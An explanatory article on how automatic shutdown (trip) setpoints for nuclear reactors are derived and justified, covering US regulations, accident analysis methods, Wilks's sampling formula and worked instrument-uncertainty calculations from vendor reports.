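# How automatic shutdown thresholds are set and justified, and whether the methods carry over to learned controllers

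## What is an automatic shutdown threshold, and what must justify it?

An automatic shutdown threshold is the value of a measured quantity, such as pressure, temperature or neutron flux, at which equipment shuts down a hazardous plant without waiting for a person to decide. Engineers call the shutdown a trip and the threshold a trip setpoint. Nuclear reactors have many of them, and chemical plants, aircraft and fusion experiments rely on similar devices. Engineers justify a setpoint by arguing that the plant will remain intact if the trip starts at that value, even when the instrument is somewhat wrong and the accident is severe. Some engineers now want to use the same kind of trip with controllers trained on data, whose rules nobody wrote down. Whether they can depends on the assumptions behind that argument.

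In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. If the turbine suddenly stops taking steam, the core keeps producing heat but less of it can escape, so the water warms and expands, and the pressure rises. The plant's ordinary control system responds first, spraying cooler water into the tank that regulates pressure and reducing the reactor's power. This is usually enough. If the pressure still reaches the setpoint, a different set of instruments cuts the current to the latches that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

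### Protection and control

Those different instruments, with the logic and switches behind them, make up the protection system. US licensing rules treat its job as distinct from the control system's. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, described both jobs in a 2015 draft guide, now public in NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. The agency never issued the draft and it has no regulatory standing, but it explains the ideas more carefully than most official texts. Criterion 13 of the General Design Criteria, the minimum design requirements for US reactors, requires controls that keep variables within prescribed operating ranges. Criterion 20 requires a protection system that acts automatically to keep the fuel within its design limits and that senses accident conditions.

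Designers keep the control and protection systems separate so that a single faulty sensor doesn't both start an accident and disable the defence against it. Suppose both systems read the same pressure sensor, and it sticks at a low value. The control system switches on heaters, which raise the real pressure, and the protection system does nothing because it receives the same low reading. If the protection system had its own sensor and logic, it would take a second fault to disable it.

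Separation also shortens the argument needed to justify a trip. Operators tune the control system for steady output and may change it often, but the analyst doesn't have to prove that it is good. The analyst can assume that it has failed or made matters worse, and then show that the protection system copes anyway.

### Five values on one scale

Several values with similar names lie between normal operation and damage. Invented round figures for coolant pressure help to keep them in order.

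The highest value is the safety limit, say 190 bar. The pressure must not exceed it if a physical barrier, here the steel of the coolant system, is to stay intact. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines safety limits as those "necessary to reasonably protect the integrity of certain physical barriers" against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity.

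The analytical limit, say 168 bar, is set below the safety limit and is the value at which the safety analysis assumes that the trip occurs. The gap of 22 bar is needed because pressure keeps rising after the trip signal while the electronics respond, the rods fall, and heat stored in the fuel flows into the water. The analyst simulates the worst transient with a trip at 168 bar and checks that the peak stays under 190 bar. According to the International Society of Automation's recommended practice *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), such simulations include assumptions about how fast the instruments respond but normally leave out how accurate they are.

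The next value down, the limiting trip setpoint, is the least cautious setting that still protects the analytical limit after allowing for instrument error. If the total loop uncertainty, the combined error allowance for everything from the sensor to the trip device, is 3 bar, the limiting trip setpoint is 165 bar. An analyst could instead include instrument error in the accident simulation. ISA accepts that either method can protect the plant, but notes that practice has moved towards a separate, explicit allowance, which has the advantage of being visible to reviewers.

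The nominal trip setpoint is the setting that technicians actually aim for. It may equal the limiting trip setpoint or lie on the cautious side of it; 164 bar would leave 1 bar of optional margin. Well below that is the normal operating range, perhaps 153 to 158 bar, within which the control system holds the pressure through everyday swings. Going up the scale, then:

normal operating range < nominal trip setpoint ≤ limiting trip setpoint < analytical limit < safety limit

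For a quantity that is dangerous when it falls, such as coolant flow or water level, the order runs the other way.

All five have the same units, but they are different kinds of things. The safety limit is a claim about what the steel or fuel can withstand. The analytical limit is an assumption inside a simulation, and the limiting trip setpoint is the result of a calculation. The nominal trip setpoint is the only one a technician can set directly. Plants also use the words differently, and in the 2015 draft NRC staff concede that no universally accepted terminology exists. They treat analytical limits as "surrogate safety limits", reasoning that a plant protects the real safety limit only by protecting the analytical one. On that view, a setpoint that fails to protect the analytical limit of 168 bar is a serious matter even if the steel would have held at 180 bar.

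### The setpoint and the actual trip point

Everyday speech runs together the number on the calibration sheet and the pressure at which the reactor really shuts down. The 2015 draft separates them. A setpoint is the value at which a channel (one chain of instruments from sensor to trip device) trips during a test, or at which its designers intend it to trip in service. The trip point, which the draft spells "trippoint", is the value at which the channel does trip under operating conditions. NRC staff relate the two in one line:

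trip point = measured setpoint + unknown error

The trip point is a random quantity, even though the setpoint is fixed, because the error varies from one occasion to the next and nobody can observe it directly. A channel set at 164 bar with errors of up to 3 bar either way will trip somewhere between 161 and 167 bar, but no one can predict exactly where.

According to the draft, even calibration leaves the exact trip point unknown, because the test equipment has errors of its own. The 2006 edition of ISA's setpoint standard, by contrast, referred to an "actual trip setpoint" that is known at the time of measurement. Conditions during an accident may also be nothing like those during the test. For example, a transmitter that a technician checked in a cool, dry room may have to work in hot steam.

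Digital equipment eliminates setpoint drift because software compares the measured value with a stored number. The sensor and the analog-to-digital converter still have errors, so the trip point remains random.

A threshold can therefore be wrong in two ways. The plant may trip too late, after the true pressure has passed the analytical limit. The plant is then in a condition that nobody analysed, so the degree of protection is unknown, though the pressure may still be well below the safety limit and the barrier may hold. Or the plant may trip when no dangerous condition exists, which reduces output and strains the equipment.

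Lowering the setpoint makes late trips rarer and needless trips more common. Reducing the error makes both less common. If the total loop uncertainty in the example were 8 bar instead of 3, the limiting trip setpoint would fall to 160 bar, only 2 bar above the everyday swings. A channel set there could trip at 152 bar, below the bottom of the normal operating range. The operator would then have to buy better instruments, run the plant at a lower pressure, or find a less pessimistic analysis that supports a higher analytical limit, and much of the argument about setpoints is about which of these to do.

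### The legal test

US law addresses late trips in Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs technical specifications, the operating limits and conditions in a reactor's licence. The section calls the values at which protective devices act "limiting safety system settings". Where such a setting concerns a variable that has a safety limit, paragraph (c)(1)(ii)(A) requires the setting to be chosen so that "automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation before a safety ...". If the plant exceeds a safety limit anyway, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC gives permission. If the operator finds that the protection system does not work as required, it must take appropriate action, notify the NRC and record the cause.

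This test concerns the outcome. It contains no formula, does not mention an analytical limit or instrument error, and does not specify how severe the abnormal situation may be. The preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), citing the 1987 edition of the regulations, describes the test as correcting "the most severe abnormal situation anticipated", a phrase that is not in the current text. In practice, the plant's safety analysis report supplies the missing details, because § 50.36 also requires the technical specifications to be derived from it.

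Another regulation, § 50.55a(h), makes certain engineering standards binding, including IEEE 603-1991, which requires a documented methodology for the uncertainty allowance but does not specify which one to use. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the fourth revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.105, describes one approach that the agency's staff accept. Operators may use another method if they can show that it supports the findings the NRC has to make.

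Since 2025 the NRC has been rewriting much of the regulation around this test. Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, directed the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Section 50.36 itself was last amended on 30 December 2024, according to the eCFR text of 9 July 2026. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors already authorised by the Energy Department or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that, according to the agency, the rule changes no underlying requirement.

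A much larger package is still only a proposal. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued in July 2026, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria, including Criterion 20 on automatic protection, without an exemption. It would also let applicants choose to replace prescriptive acceptance criteria with risk-informed ones. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal's summary of major provisions does not name § 50.36, but setpoint practice contains a good deal of deliberate conservatism, so the evidence that satisfies § 50.36 could change even if its wording does not.

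Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. For a second rule on reactor licensing and oversight, it gives 14 September 2026 for the proposal and 31 March 2027 for the final rule. It also lists 30 October 2026 for a rule adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603. New plants can instead be licensed under Part 53, which the NRC published as a final rule in March 2026. Under Part 53, eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* requires technical specifications to define the conditions or limitations that safety-related equipment needs to do its job.

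### Why formal methods arose

The outcome test in § 50.36 dates from 1968, and for some years plants had no common method for meeting it. By the mid-1970s, technicians at US plants kept finding trip setpoints outside the values in the plants' licences, a problem the industry called setpoint drift. Operators had to report these irregularities to the NRC, and they were filing large numbers of what are now called licensee event reports.

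Some instruments were faulty, but the most common cause, according to ISA, was the original choice of setpoint. Engineers had not left enough margin for instrument accuracy, the expected environment and small variations in calibration. Some had set the trip exactly at the licence limit, so even a slight drift in the wrong direction put the plant out of compliance. Others had placed the setpoint very near the end of the instrument's range. If a transmitter cannot register pressures above 170 bar and the setpoint is 169.5, a small drift can move the setpoint out of range, and the channel will then not trip at any pressure. ISA records that this happened.

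ISA, then the Instrument Society of America, set up a subcommittee in April 1975 to review the problem. The subcommittee produced a standard, now numbered 67.04.01, that has gone through several editions. The NRC endorsed the 1994 edition, with clarifications, in 1999 and the 2018 edition in 2021. The preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), which ISA reaffirmed without amendments in 2025, still describes the setpoints with no margin.

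Problems continued for a time after operators set up formal programmes. NRC staff write in the 2021 guide that operators discovered conflicts between the setpoints in their calibration procedures and the results of their own engineering calculations. The conflicts arose partly from confusion over how a setpoint found during a test related to the value in the licence.

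## Where does the limit that a trip protects come from?

The analytical limit is a value that an analyst enters into an accident simulation and then has to justify. In the earlier example it was 168 bar, 22 bar below the safety limit of 190 bar. That gap depends on which accidents the analyst considers, how quickly the protective equipment responds, and how pessimistic the simulation's assumptions are.

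### From an accident to a number

The analyst assumes an event, such as a sudden loss of steam flow to the turbine, and a state of the plant when it begins. A computer model calculates pressure, temperature and power over time. When the simulated pressure reaches a candidate limit, the model simulates a trip, including the delays of the real equipment. If the pressure peaks below the safety limit, the candidate is acceptable for that event. Otherwise, the analyst tries a lower value or the designers change the plant. The analyst repeats this for every event that relies on the same trip, and the most demanding event determines the limit.

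The delay has several parts. NuScale's *US460 Generic Technical Specifications*, written for a small American reactor design, define a channel response time, which runs from the moment the variable passes its setpoint until the signal reaches the digital logic. NuScale adds an allowance for the logic and an actuation response time, which ends when the breakers have opened or the valves have reached their final position. The control rods still have to fall after the breakers open, so the simulation must include that time as well.

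Some variables take much longer to measure than others. NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question*, a set of answers to NRC reviewers that the company extended during 2024, includes a table of analytical limits and their delays. The delay is 2.0 seconds for high pressure and 8.0 seconds for high temperature in the coolant leaving the core, where the thermometer sits in a metal sleeve that has to warm up before the reading changes. A signal that detects dilution of the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant has a delay of 150 seconds, which is tolerable only because the dilution is slow.

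A rough formula shows why speed matters:

analytical limit ≤ safety limit − (rate of rise × delay) − further rise while the trip takes effect

If the pressure climbs at 5 bar per second during a 2-second delay, then rises another 12 bar while the rods fall and the fuel gives up its stored heat, the analytical limit can be no higher than 190 − 10 − 12 = 168 bar. If the pressure climbs at 8 bar per second, the limit drops to 162 bar, and in practice probably lower, because the rise after the delay usually grows too. Subtracting the 3 bar allowance for instrument error from 162 bar gives a limiting trip setpoint of 159 bar, only 1 bar above the normal operating range.

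Designers can recover some of that room with faster equipment. At 8 bar per second, each second saved recovers 8 bar. They can also trip on a quantity that changes earlier. In addition to the ordinary trip on high power, NuScale's design has a trip on the rate at which power changes, which can act while the power itself is still normal. The analytical limit for the rate trip is 7.5 percent of rated power in 30 seconds.

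The accident may also disturb the measurement. When the water around a reactor core cools, it becomes denser and stops more neutrons before they reach the detectors outside, so the indicated power can be too low just as the real power rises. NuScale allows 7 percent for this when the surrounding water cools by up to 10 °F, and another 0.7 percent for each additional degree. The allowance is part of the accident analysis because its size depends on the accident.

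### The bounding approach

Nobody knows exactly what state the plant will be in when an accident starts, or how closely the model will match it. The older way to deal with this is to choose deliberately pessimistic values, called bounding values, for everything that matters. The analyst assumes high initial power, long delays and failed equipment. If the plant survives the calculated accident, it should do better in a real one.

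US rules for the loss-of-coolant accident define the limits in unusual detail. In this accident a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it, so the important trip is the signal that starts emergency cooling. Section 50.46, reproduced in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2200 °F (about 1204 °C), and calculated oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. It also sets criteria for hydrogen production, the shape of the core and long-term cooling, and requires the analyst to consider breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe.

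One permitted way to do the calculation is in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, which prescribes many of the assumptions. The main ones are these:

| Quantity | Required assumption | Effect in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial power | At least 1.02 times licensed power, unless the operator justifies a smaller allowance for instrument error | More heat in the fuel at the start |
| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard, for a reactor that has run indefinitely | More heat after shutdown |
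| Reaction between hot cladding and steam | The Baker-Just equation of 1962, with an unlimited supply of steam | Additional heat and oxidation |
| Boiling on the fuel surface | Once efficient boiling breaks down while coolant is rushing out, it doesn't return during that phase, even if calculated conditions would allow it | Poorer cooling |
| Emergency water | For certain breaks in pressurised-water reactors, water injected early in the accident never reaches the core | Later refilling |
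| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened | Less water available |

A reviewer can check such an analysis item by item. According to D'Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, early licensing calculations used conservative codes and inputs mostly because the physics was hard to model with limited computers and too little data. The approach outlasted those conditions, and most emergency cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K in 2000, when the NRC relaxed the power assumption. That change later helped operators raise output.

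The weakness of using pessimistic inputs is that the result doesn't show the true margin. If five independent inputs each have a one in twenty chance of being as bad as the analyst assumes, the chance that all five are that bad together is one in 3.2 million. A plant with a calculated temperature just under 2200 °F might therefore have hundreds of degrees to spare. But pessimism about decay heat might also be hiding an optimistic error elsewhere in the calculation.

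Appendix K contains an example of such an error. It restricts the use of the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a 1963 formula for heat transfer through a film of steam, because the formula predicts too much cooling under some conditions. But a model that the NRC approved before 17 October 1988 may keep the formula until someone changes the model, or corrects an error in it, in a way that significantly reduces its overall conservatism. A drop of 50 °F in the calculated peak temperature counts as significant. The regulators were relying on excess conservatism elsewhere in the model to compensate for a known error. This is reasonable, but it means that an engineer can't safely remove an "excessive" assumption without finding out which errors it compensates for.

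Which assumption is pessimistic also depends on what is being tested. An analyst checking whether the containment building will hold assumes conditions that make the pressure inside it high. For checking whether emergency water will refill the core, Appendix K requires a low containment pressure, because low pressure hinders refilling. Both calculations are cautious, but the accidents they describe could not happen together.

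A pessimistic assumption can even change the order of events. If an analyst exaggerates the heat in a slow loss of cooling, the simulated pressure may reach 168 bar within a minute and trip the reactor. In the real plant, the pressure might level off at 166 bar, and the reactor would stay at power while its supply of cooling water ran down. The exaggerated case has more heat, but the protection system also acts sooner. Analysts therefore have to try a range of cases even within the bounding approach. Appendix K requires at least three values of the coefficient that governs how fast water leaves a break, and more if the hottest result occurs at a value outside the usual range.

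### Best estimate plus uncertainty

The alternative is to model the accident as realistically as possible and then estimate how wrong the answer could be. NRC (1988) amended § 50.46 and Appendix K, and under the present text a realistic model is the default and Appendix K is the other option. The analyst must compare the model with experiments, identify the uncertainties in the method and the inputs, and account for them so that there is "a high level of probability" of meeting the criteria. The regulation doesn't define that phrase numerically, but analysts commonly use the 95/95 criterion, which means 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of cases lie within the bound.

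There are intermediate choices between these two. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-2, Rev. 1) covers a conservative approach, a combined approach, and best estimate analysis with or without quantified uncertainty. In a combined analysis, the computer code is realistic but the analyst keeps pessimistic starting conditions and equipment failures, which avoids assigning a probability to a failed pump. Analysts usually assume pessimistic equipment failures even in best estimate plus uncertainty, and reserve the statistics for physical quantities. A best estimate without quantified uncertainty shows what will probably happen, which is useful for planning and for very rare accidents, but alone it is weak support for a trip that has to work.

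The NRC's 2026 proposal would set the method for analysing an event partly by how often the event is likely to start. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) describes the accompanying draft guidance in its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would still need traditional conservative analysis. For events between that frequency and once in a million reactor-years, applicants would use best estimate methods and evaluate the key uncertainties. Rarer events would not normally need analysis. ACRS considers the scheme viable and favours "justified reduction in the excessive conservatism" of prescriptive rules, but warns that removing requirements could accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities.

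Under the same proposal, the NRC would let operators change some analytical methods without prior review if they run an acceptable programme for checking models and quantifying their uncertainty. Power Magazine describes this as a move from reviewing each model to reviewing the process that establishes its credibility. The change could bring better models into use sooner, but it would also put more weight on the operator's own judgement of how wrong a model might be, which is the hardest part of a best-estimate analysis.

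### Wilks's formula

To quantify the uncertainty, the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value for each at random, and runs the accident simulation. Repeating the draw and the simulation many times produces a spread of peak temperatures. A large accident code can be slow, so analysts want to know the minimum number of runs they need. They usually calculate it with a result that the American statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

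Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but by definition a random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all fall below T is 0.95ⁿ. In every other case at least one run is above T, and then the largest result is above T as well, so at least 95 percent of all possible runs lie below that largest result. Hence:

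confidence = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The confidence is 94.9 percent for n = 58 and 95.2 percent for n = 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs whose largest result can serve as a 95/95 bound. If that result is below 2200 °F, the analyst can claim to have met the temperature criterion at the 95/95 level.

The formula does not depend on the shape of the temperature distribution or on the number of uncertain inputs. With 30 inputs, trying every combination of high and low values would take more than a billion runs, while random sampling takes 59, the same as for one input.

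The largest of 59 results is a noisy bound. On average it lies above 98.3 percent of the population, so it usually overstates the 95th percentile the analyst wanted, and a different set of random numbers may give a quite different maximum. An analyst can get a steadier bound, still with 95 percent confidence, by using the second-largest result of 93 runs or the third-largest of 124.

Specialists have disagreed about what to do when there are several criteria. If the analyst wants simultaneous upper bounds on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, the usual extension of the formula requires 124 runs. If the analyst only needs to know whether a simulated accident meets all the criteria, each run is a pass or a fail, and 59 passes out of 59 are enough. Both calculations are right, but they apply to different questions, and analysts have to make clear in the safety case which question they are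 asking.

Repeated attempts are a more serious problem. A design that meets the criteria in only 95 percent of cases has a 4.8 percent chance of passing all 59 runs. If its owner may draw up to three sets of runs and discard any that fail, the chance that at least one set passes rises to nearly 14 percent. The analyst therefore has to fix the number of runs and the random draw beforehand, and account for any repeat.

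The choice of which inputs to sample also matters. Suppose a plant fails only for a narrow band of pipe-break sizes that makes up 3 percent of the sampled range. Fifty-nine runs have a 17 percent chance of missing the band. The claim that 95 percent of cases are acceptable would also be true of this plant, even though the plant fails whenever the break falls in the band. Section 50.46 requires enough calculations to cover "the most severe postulated loss-of-coolant accidents", which is hard to reconcile with treating break size as one more random input. An analyst can avoid this problem by finding the worst break first, then holding it fixed while sampling the other inputs.

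Some uncertain inputs don't vary from one accident to the next. For example, the rate at which hot cladding reacts with steam at a given temperature has one true value, but experiments have measured it imperfectly. If the true value is unfavourable, it will be unfavourable in every accident. When analysts sample this rate together with quantities that do vary, the resulting percentage is partly a frequency and partly a degree of belief.

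The largest assumption is that the model is sound. If the code omits a phenomenon or the input distributions are too narrow, all 59 runs share the mistake, and adding more runs would not correct it. Only comparison with experiments can expose it, and most experiments are done at a smaller scale than a reactor. Section 50.46 partly addresses this problem for both realistic and Appendix K models. Operators must file a report at least once a year on changes and errors that affect the calculated temperature, and within 30 days if the shifts in peak temperature total more than 50 °F. The total ignores sign, so two 30 °F errors in opposite directions count as 60 °F. The reports therefore show how much a model has changed since its approval, even when the shifts cancel out in the final temperature.

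### A limit with two sides

Tripping early is mostly the cautious choice for a reactor shutdown, although it can cause needless trips. Other protective actions, such as NuScale's emergency cooling, are violent enough to cause trouble if they start too soon.

The reactor vessel in this design stands inside a close-fitting steel containment vessel, which sits in a pool of water. To start emergency cooling, valves at the top of the reactor vessel open and release steam into the containment. The steam condenses there, giving its heat to the pool, and the water flows back through a second set of valves. The protection system opens the first valves when the water in the riser, the passage above the core, falls to a low level. NuScale's audit response puts the analytical limit for this action between 540 and 552 inches above the bottom of the pool.

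The lower end guards against opening the valves too late, after the vessel has lost too much water. The upper end limits the peak pressure in the containment, which receives hot, high-pressure steam all at once when the valves open. A separate system removes heat from the reactor before then. If the valves open early, this system has had less time to work, so more energy remains in the vessel and the containment pressure peaks higher. NuScale also analyses an unprompted opening of the valves as a separate accident, because the sudden loss of pressure makes water boil in the core and reduces the margin for removing heat from the fuel.

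The setpoint has little effect in this plant. In two otherwise identical cases, moving actuation from 540 to 552 inches changed the peak containment pressure by less than 5 psi, against a margin of more than 200 psi, and the minimum water level barely changed. The setpoint did change how the smaller steam leaks progressed. With actuation at 540 inches, the reactor had cooled so much by the time the level fell that an interlock blocked the signal. Emergency cooling then waited for a second signal at 460 to 472 inches, and this delay led to a much lower containment pressure. NuScale would have missed that sequence if it had simulated only the early case.

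NRC reviewers were more concerned about whether the simulated level matched what the sensor would detect. In an accident, steam bubbles swell the water, so a sensor may still be wet when much less water remains than its position suggests. NuScale replied that its model starts emergency cooling when the liquid fraction in a particular cell of the computational grid falls below 10 percent, which allows for the swelling. But the grid is coarse, with the chosen cell at about 550 inches and the next one down well below 540, so the company tested the late case with a value outside the range. That errs on the side of delay, but it also shows that an analytical limit can look more precise than the model behind it.

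The sensors had passed only proof-of-concept tests and were not yet fully qualified. The reviewers asked NuScale to add the sensors' performance requirements to the formal inspections and tests for each reactor. NuScale declined, arguing that its results were insensitive to the level at which cooling starts and that its quality assurance programme would verify the sensors.

Whichever sensor the company installs must work within a window 12 inches high. A setpoint in the middle leaves 6 inches for error in either direction, and moving it away from one limit brings it closer to the other.

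## How is the setpoint calculated from the limit?

Once there is an analytical limit, an engineer estimates how far off the instruments could be and sets the trip at least that far on the cautious side of the limit. Reactor vendors usually keep the error figures for their own instruments confidential, but Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012) includes a complete calculation for a high-pressure trip. The report was written for mPower, a small American reactor that was never built, and the company calls the calculation typical rather than specific to that design.

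### A worked example

The analytical limit is 1047.0 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about 72 bar. In normal operation the pressure goes no higher than 892 psig, so the setpoint must lie in the 155 psi between the two.

A transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and a digital protection system compares that signal with the setpoint. The transmitter's calibrated span runs from 100 to 1200 psig, so an error of 1 percent of span is 11 psi. Babcock & Wilcox allows for seven errors:

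| Source of error | What the allowance covers | Allowance (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | The transmitter's error under the conditions its manufacturer specifies | 2.75 |
| Drift | Change in the transmitter's output over time, with no change in pressure or surroundings to explain it | 13.75 |
| Power supply | Effect of variations in the transmitter's electrical supply | 0.55 |
| As-left tolerance | How far from the exact value a technician may leave the transmitter after calibration | 5.50 |
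| Test equipment | Error in the gauges and meters that technicians use for calibration | 0.69 |
| Environment | Effects of temperature, humidity, radiation and vibration on the transmitter | 27.50 |
| Digital protection system | Error in converting and processing the signal | 1.10 |

The figures for reference accuracy, drift, power supply and the digital system are typical manufacturers' values. The as-left tolerance is a maintenance rule, which the company made wider than the transmitter's accuracy to save technicians' time. For test equipment, the company assumed a figure of one quarter of the transmitter's reference accuracy and relied on plant procedures to ensure this. The environmental figure is a single bounding value of 2.5 percent of span, which the company checked against the manufacturer's data.

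Babcock & Wilcox also assumed that the channel has no errors with a fixed direction, that no two errors share a cause, and that errors from the wiring and from the process itself are negligible. It then squared the seven allowances, added the squares and took the square root. Engineers call this root-sum-square:

total loop uncertainty = √(2.75² + 13.75² + 0.55² + 5.50² + 0.69² + 27.50² + 1.10²) = 31.4 psi

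The rest is subtraction:

limiting trip setpoint = 1047.0 − 31.4 = 1015.6 psig

nominal trip setpoint = 1015.6 − 55.0 = 960.6 psig

operating margin = 960.6 − 892.0 = 68.6 psi

The 55 psi in the second line is a discretionary margin, which the engineers chose by judgement. The operating margin in the last line is the distance between the top of the normal range and the setpoint, and it keeps ordinary swings in pressure from tripping the plant.

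### Why random errors don't simply add

Adding the seven allowances directly would give 51.8 psi and a limiting trip setpoint of 995.2 psig, about 20 psi lower. That setpoint would be right if every error reached its bound at once and made the instrument read low, the dangerous direction for a trip on rising pressure. Independent errors rarely do that, for the same reason that the pessimistic inputs to an accident analysis rarely coincide in a real accident.

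An error is random, as engineers use the word here, if nobody can predict its value on a given occasion and it is as likely to be positive as negative. Two errors are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Statisticians measure the spread of an error by its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, and for any two errors A and B:

variance of (A + B) = variance of A + variance of B + 2 × covariance of A and B

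The covariance measures how much the two errors tend to move together. It is zero for independent errors, so their variances add. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. For example, standard deviations of 3 psi and 4 psi combine to 5 psi. Babcock & Wilcox treats each allowance as about two standard deviations, and roughly 95 percent of a bell curve lies within that distance of the mean. Allowances combine in the same way because each is the same multiple of its standard deviation.

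That argument gives the spread of the total error but not the shape of its distribution, and a range of two standard deviations holds 95 percent of cases only if that shape is close to a bell curve. *NuScale Instrument Setpoint Methodology* (NuScale, 2018) justifies a bell curve by the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve even if the individual errors do not follow one. The theorem helps most when no single error is much larger than the rest, but in the mPower channel one error is much larger.

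In March 1977 the NRC asked several utilities with Westinghouse reactors how they determined their setpoints, and Westinghouse developed its statistical method in response. Operators also had a practical reason to adopt the method, since Tuley and Miller (1984), in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, name increased margin as a direct benefit over adding the errors arithmetically. The extra margin is legitimate only if the errors are random and independent.

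### Biases and shared causes

Some errors always have the same sign. Many plants measure water level by comparing the weight of water in a vessel with that of a reference column in a pipe beside it. If an accident heats the pipe, the water in the column becomes lighter and the instrument reads too high. Engineers call this kind of error a bias. Because it can't change sign and offset other errors, they add it in full, outside the square root.

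Technicians can often correct for a bias during calibration if they know its size and direction in advance, and the setpoint calculation then no longer includes it. If they know only the size, they assume the worse direction. NuScale also does not let a helpful bias cancel a harmful one.

Errors with a common cause need different treatment. Technicians measure a transmitter's drift by comparing it with a test gauge, so any error in the gauge becomes an error in the measured drift. They calibrate the transmitter with the same kind of gauge. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Trozzo, Williams and colleagues, 2006), a later report for the AP1000 reactor, therefore adds the gauge error to both the drift allowance and the calibration allowance before squaring each. This assumes that the errors are perfectly correlated, which is the most pessimistic case.

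Treating the mPower channel this way would raise its total loop uncertainty by only about 0.4 psi, because the gauge error is small. The effect was larger for one water-level channel, where Tuley and Miller calculated a combined sensor error of 1.66 percent of span when they allowed for dependence and 1.32 percent when they ignored it.

NuScale works through an invented channel that has every kind of error, all in percent of span. It has three independent random errors of 1 percent each, and two more of 1.5 and 2 percent that depend on each other. Another error of 2.5 percent can go either way but is far from a bell curve, so NuScale treats it as a bias in both directions. Finally, there are fixed biases of +3 and −4 percent. The dependent pair adds up to 3.5, and the random part is:

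√(1² + 1² + 1² + 3.5²) = 3.9 percent

NuScale adds 2.5 and 4 percent to the square-root term to get 10.4 percent on the negative side, where the instrument reads low. On the positive side, it adds 2.5 and 3 percent to get 9.4 percent. A trip on rising pressure would need the 10.4 percent allowance, well over half of which comes from the terms outside the square root.

Engineers can therefore gain or lose much room by choosing which errors to put inside the root. Babcock & Wilcox's general formula puts the effects of accident temperature and radiation inside. NuScale puts them outside because it has little test data on how its sensors behave in an accident. Trozzo and colleagues also put them outside, arguing that qualification tests tend to produce large errors that aren't random. All three methods keep the effects of ordinary temperature changes inside the root.

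The mPower transmitter is in a building that stays mild during the accident, so this question doesn't arise in the example. If the transmitter had to work in hot steam, the calculation would need another error term. NuScale says that harsh temperatures can commonly cause errors of 5 to 10 percent, and 5 percent of this span is 55 psi. Including that under the square root with the other seven terms would give a total error of 63.3 psi and a limiting trip setpoint of 983.7 psig. Adding it after taking the root would give 86.4 psi and 960.6 psig. Adding it afterward is easier to defend, because an accident hot enough to disturb the transmitter will do so every time it happens.

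### The largest term

Squaring makes large terms count for much more than small ones. In the mPower calculation, the environmental allowance accounts for about 77 percent of the variance, drift for 19 percent, the as-left tolerance for 3 percent, and the other four terms together for about 1 percent. Removing those four would lower the total by only 0.15 psi.

Babcock & Wilcox therefore lets engineers ignore a random, independent term that is less than a tenth the size of another term for the same device, since including it would raise the combined figure by no more than about 0.5 percent. *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-17763*, an anonymous submission on the draft of the NRC's current setpoint guide, repeats NuScale's 2014 complaint about "the expansive treatment of small instrument errors with little safety significance". The arithmetic supports that complaint, at least for this channel.

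Better information about the environment would reduce the total loop uncertainty far more than halving the drift would. If further tests showed that 13.75 psi was a safe bound instead of 27.5 psi, the total would fall from 31.4 to 20.4 psi, whereas halving the drift would lower it by only 2.3 psi.

The environmental figure also has the weakest statistical basis of the seven. Babcock & Wilcox chose a value large enough to cover the manufacturer's data, rather than deriving one from a sample of measured errors, and then treated it as a random error. Current practice permits this. According to the NRC, under the 2018 edition of ISA's standard, engineers who have too little data for a statistical estimate should use a bounding value, document its basis, and combine it as though it met the 95/95 criterion.

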